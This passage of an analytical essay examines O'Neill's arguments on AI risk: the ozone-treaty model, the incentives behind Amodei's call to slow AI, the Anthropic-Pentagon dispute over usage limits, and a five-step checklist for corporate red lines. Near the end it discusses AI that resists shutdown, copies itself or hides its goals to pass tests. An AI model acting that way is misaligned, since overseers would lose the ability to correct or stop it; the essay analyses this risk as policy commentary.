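There are two problems with applying the ozone model to the worst risks. First, ozone loss was gradual and measurable, so governments had time to find out that 50 per cent wasn't enough. A review date is no help if the disaster happens before it. Second, the adjustment provision is a good way to correct a course but not to choose one, and the treaty only worked because its parties agreed on the direction, which was to make less of the chemicals. O'Neill says the direction for AI is "legible", but her sample commitment is for a company to move its customer triage to an AI-assisted system over three quarters. That is a move towards more AI, whereas Gates wanted more time.

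Gates had also warned about bioterrorism and the control of AI. O'Neill discussed neither, although less than a year earlier she had called threats to human control the cliff edge. Her subject was why institutions delay, so the omission isn't evidence that she changed her mind, but it does show how much her emphasis depends on the question she is addressing.

### Amodei's warning and what he stands to gain

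On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that work on preventing the risks needed time to keep up. Goertzel (2026) wrote in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed Amodei, Demis Hassabis did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

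O'Neill's reply on KO Insights, *AI warnings deserve attention. So do the incentives behind them*, begins with Amodei's call to slow down. The title reflects the suspicion of AI companies' motives that she had expressed in May, but it also separates her from people who dismiss such warnings as marketing. In 2023, for example, one critic called the extinction statement "self-serving hype" in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

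As with the 2023 appeals, a warning can be true even if the speaker profits from it. But incentives matter when listeners can't check a claim and have to decide how far to trust the speaker. Amodei's incentives are mixed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, while telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Warning that its product is immensely powerful could help attract investors, and a slowdown might protect its lead. But a real slowdown would delay the better models that Anthropic hopes to sell.

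Having less to gain doesn't automatically make someone a better witness. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that same month, warned that AI could end humanity. He was giving up a job, so self-interest is a weaker explanation for his warning. But Fortune (2026) complained that he had offered no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring danger signs. OpenAI had a strong interest in playing down the Hugging Face break-in, yet its account is more informative about the risk because it described a specific event that others could investigate.

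O'Neill praised Gates for disclosing his financial ties to the industry and telling readers to weigh them, but her essay didn't mention that her own firm lists Microsoft, which Gates co-founded, as a client. By her own standard, readers should know this, though it doesn't weaken her argument about the ozone treaty.

Incentives matter much more in choosing the remedy, because a company can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still prefer rules that place little burden on it. Karpf mainly objects to letting the AI industry police itself, and he can do so while allowing that Amodei's concern may be genuine. An essay in The Wire gives an earlier reason for caution, which is that Altman signed the extinction statement but also warned that OpenAI would leave Europe if regulation became too burdensome.

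Some people inside the industry now say they can't slow down alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers are asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Laws would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, which partly meets Karpf's objection, but legislators would still have to check whether principles written by the leading company favour it. O'Neill had already said in 2025 that enforcement must come from states, a position that doesn't depend on Amodei's motives.

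## Her advice to companies: fix the limits before the pressure comes

In *What Matters Next* (2025), O'Neill teaches managers to weigh one harm against another. In her 2026 essay *The Anthropic Test*, she also tells them to choose a few uses of AI that they will refuse without any such weighing.

### The decision tools of What Matters Next

A careless decision can be repeated at scale, which is a reason for caution. But in the book's introduction, O'Neill also warns that people have evolved to play it safe, even when it would be more rational to take an opportunity.

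Her first tool is therefore to weigh the harms of action against the harms of inaction. For example, an employer might suspect that its hiring software is biased. More applicants will unfairly lose jobs if the employer keeps using the software while it investigates for a year, but a replacement rushed in without testing may be just as biased. O'Neill admits that the two kinds of harm are hard to tell apart, but she insists that delay gets worse once a company knows it is hurting people.

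"Through-line thinking" means tracing how a decision affects later decisions and the larger system. Applicants the software rejects this year will never appear in the employer's records of successful staff. If the next version is trained on those records, it will have even fewer examples of good employees from the rejected group. A manager who looked only at this year's hires would miss this effect.

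KO Insights defines ethical acceleration in the book guide as "moving at the speed of technology without abandoning human values". The employer could act both quickly and humanely by switching off automatic rejections today, asking staff to read the applications, and testing a replacement before buying it. But the guide goes too far in calling the conflict between innovation and ethics a "false dichotomy", because testing takes time and a competitor that skips it can sell its product sooner.

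These tools help organise a decision, but they allow any use of AI that someone can justify with a good enough argument. A manager who badly wants to keep a large customer can usually find such an argument, which is a good reason to put some uses off limits beforehand.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

O'Neill's example is Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which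 weapons attack without meaningful human control.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

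The Pentagon had a serious argument. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic asked Palantir, a defence contractor, whether the operation had used Anthropic's AI. Anthropic called the question routine, but Fortune (2026) reported that it alarmed Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with the company. He imagined that in the next fight "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" and left American troops at risk.

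The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, made the point more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argued that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger an operation even if the supplier does not want to sabotage it, and that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the public. Nobody elected Amodei, and this is a good argument for buying from another supplier, which he had offered to make easier, but it is a much weaker argument for punishing the company.

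Judges have disagreed about the punishment. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. She found that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon has installed it. That addresses the fear of remote interference, but not the fear that Claude's training might lead it to refuse an order on its own.

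In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials backed the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, DefenseScoop). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request.

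### Why O'Neill thinks Anthropic's limits held

O'Neill wrote her essay soon after the designation, before any of these rulings. She concedes that the Pentagon's position "isn't unreasonable on its face", but calls "any lawful use" a floor rather than a strategy, because a lawful act can still be a bad one. Amodei, for example, objected to mass surveillance and told the Pentagon that AI allows new kinds of it that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully collect scattered records about millions of people, and AI could then assemble them into a detailed profile of each person, which human analysts would never have had time to do.

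Her main claim is that companies should set their limits before they come under pressure. She argues in the KO Insights essay that Anthropic's limits held because the company had already built them into its model, written them into contracts and stated them in public. If a company first thinks of a limit when a powerful customer is pressing it, she says, the limit is only a negotiating position.

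The court record supports part of this. Anthropic's policy for military users had always banned the two disputed uses, and the Pentagon had granted the company a top-secret clearance with those bans in place, so Anthropic could show that its objection wasn't new. But O'Neill was mostly wrong about the model. Judge Lin described the military restrictions as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and the company couldn't directly see how the Pentagon was using Claude.

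Her explanation also doesn't account for why these two limits survived when others didn't. The restrictions that Anthropic gave up were in its usage policy too, but its leaders were willing to lose the contract only over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Writing a limit down early makes it easier to defend, but somebody still has to accept what the company will lose by keeping it. O'Neill recognises this when she tells leaders to decide in advance what they are willing to lose.

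### The five steps, applied to a hiring model

O'Neill turns the lesson into a checklist of five steps. In the second step, she mentions a hiring model that learned from biased past decisions and now screens out qualified people from underrepresented groups. She doesn't develop the example, but it can illustrate all five steps if we imagine a company that sells such a model to employers.

O'Neill advises a company to start by defining three to five non-negotiables, each with an explicit legal, ethical or safety reason, because "vague discomfort" won't hold up in a hard negotiation. For a company that sells hiring software, a ban on bias would be too vague, since no customer will ask for a biased model. A better rule would bar employers from using the software to reject applicants automatically until someone has tested it for differences between groups. The stated reason would be that an untested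 model could deny thousands of people work because of their race or sex.

Next, the company maps who could get hurt, including people who never bought the product. Here the applicants matter most. The company could measure the harm by comparing selection rates. Suppose, using invented numbers that are not O'Neill's, that 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the software selects 40 from the first group and 24 from the second. Dividing the lower rate, 24 per cent, by the higher, 40 per cent, gives 0.6. Under the four-fifths guideline, which US regulators adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of possible discrimination. The software would have had to select at least 32 people from the second group to reach 0.8.

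With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty. But the ratio doesn't show whether the 76 rejected people were qualified. To find out, the company would have to compare applicants with similar skills and experience.

The third step is to publish the commitment and make sure the largest customers have seen it and, ideally, signed it. The company might announce that it will investigate any ratio below 0.8 and turn off automatic rejection while it does so. Employers would then know about the rule before they depended on the software.

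O'Neill also wants the limit written into the contract and, where possible, built into the product. The licence could require employers to share their selection figures, and the software could keep automatic rejection disabled until they do. This would give the company more control than Anthropic had over the Pentagon's use of Claude.

Finally, the company rehearses its response to pressure. Its managers might imagine that their biggest customer demands the locked feature by Friday and says that using it is lawful. The customer may be right, because a ratio of 0.6 does not prove illegal discrimination. American employers can defend a selection method by showing that the job requires it. The managers decide now who has the authority to refuse and what they would tell staff and investors, because it is much easier to be honest about this when no money is at stake.

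### When a competitor accepts the work

A company that follows all five steps can still lose the customer to a less careful competitor. Tech Times reported in *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) that by June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude. Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that by September about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic competes with OpenAI.

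Refusing was also expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A smaller company might not have survived that loss. O'Neill worried that the government's response would frighten other suppliers out of setting limits, which seems likely.

The usual answer to this problem is a law that binds every competitor, and O'Neill says states must enforce red lines. But in this dispute the state was the customer demanding that a company remove its red lines. The EU AI Act, her favourite example of enforceable rules, would not have helped either, because it excludes defence entirely, as Constantin points out.

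Companies also abandon their own limits. In 2018 Google, one of O'Neill's listed clients, publicly promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The promise was specific, public and years old, so it met much of O'Neill's test, but Google removed it in February 2025. Contracts may not help much either, because a customer will readily agree to delete a clause that restricts it, and the people the clause protects have no say.

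In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues measured how well companies keep such promises. They turned eight commitments that AI companies had made to the White House into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI did best, with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did especially badly on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17 per cent on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

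A low score means that outsiders can't tell whether a company kept its promise. The company may have done the work without disclosing it, and there are good reasons to keep some security measures secret. O'Neill's checklist has the same weakness, since it includes publishing commitments but not evidence that companies are keeping them. The hiring company could easily fix this by publishing its selection ratios every year and letting an independent auditor check them.

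### Do the steps reach the threats she fears most?

O'Neill suggests mass biometric surveillance, autonomous lethal targeting and manipulative behavioural profiling as uses of AI that companies might refuse outright. Her 2025 list of existential threats also included autonomous weapons, so her advice covers part of what she called the cliff edge.

Her advice helps much less with AI that resists shutdown or copies itself, because a system can do these things without any customer asking for them. A developer could turn down every harmful contract and still build a model that evades control.

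Companies could extend her method to cover such behaviour. A developer could refuse to release any model that resists shutdown in testing, and an electricity company could refuse to let AI run its grid unless engineers had a manual override. O'Neill doesn't propose rules like these, but they could fall under her fourth step, which asks companies to make harmful configurations difficult or impossible. They would be worth having, but the system in Häggström's scenario would pass the developer's test, because it hides its goals while people can still switch it off.

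Her advice also has a commercial purpose. O'Neill recommends her firm's advisory practice twice in *The Anthropic Test* and says every organisation with an AI strategy should be watching the dispute. She has asked readers to consider the incentives behind AI companies' warnings, and the same caution applies to a consultant who describes an urgent problem and sells help with it. But the checklist is free, and a company could follow most of it without hiring her, so the sales pitch is not a strong reason to distrust the checklist.

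The checklist is evidence that O'Neill sincerely believes in limits, because few companies want a consultant to tell them to turn down legal and profitable work. Like her other advice to clients, it gives no indication of how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.
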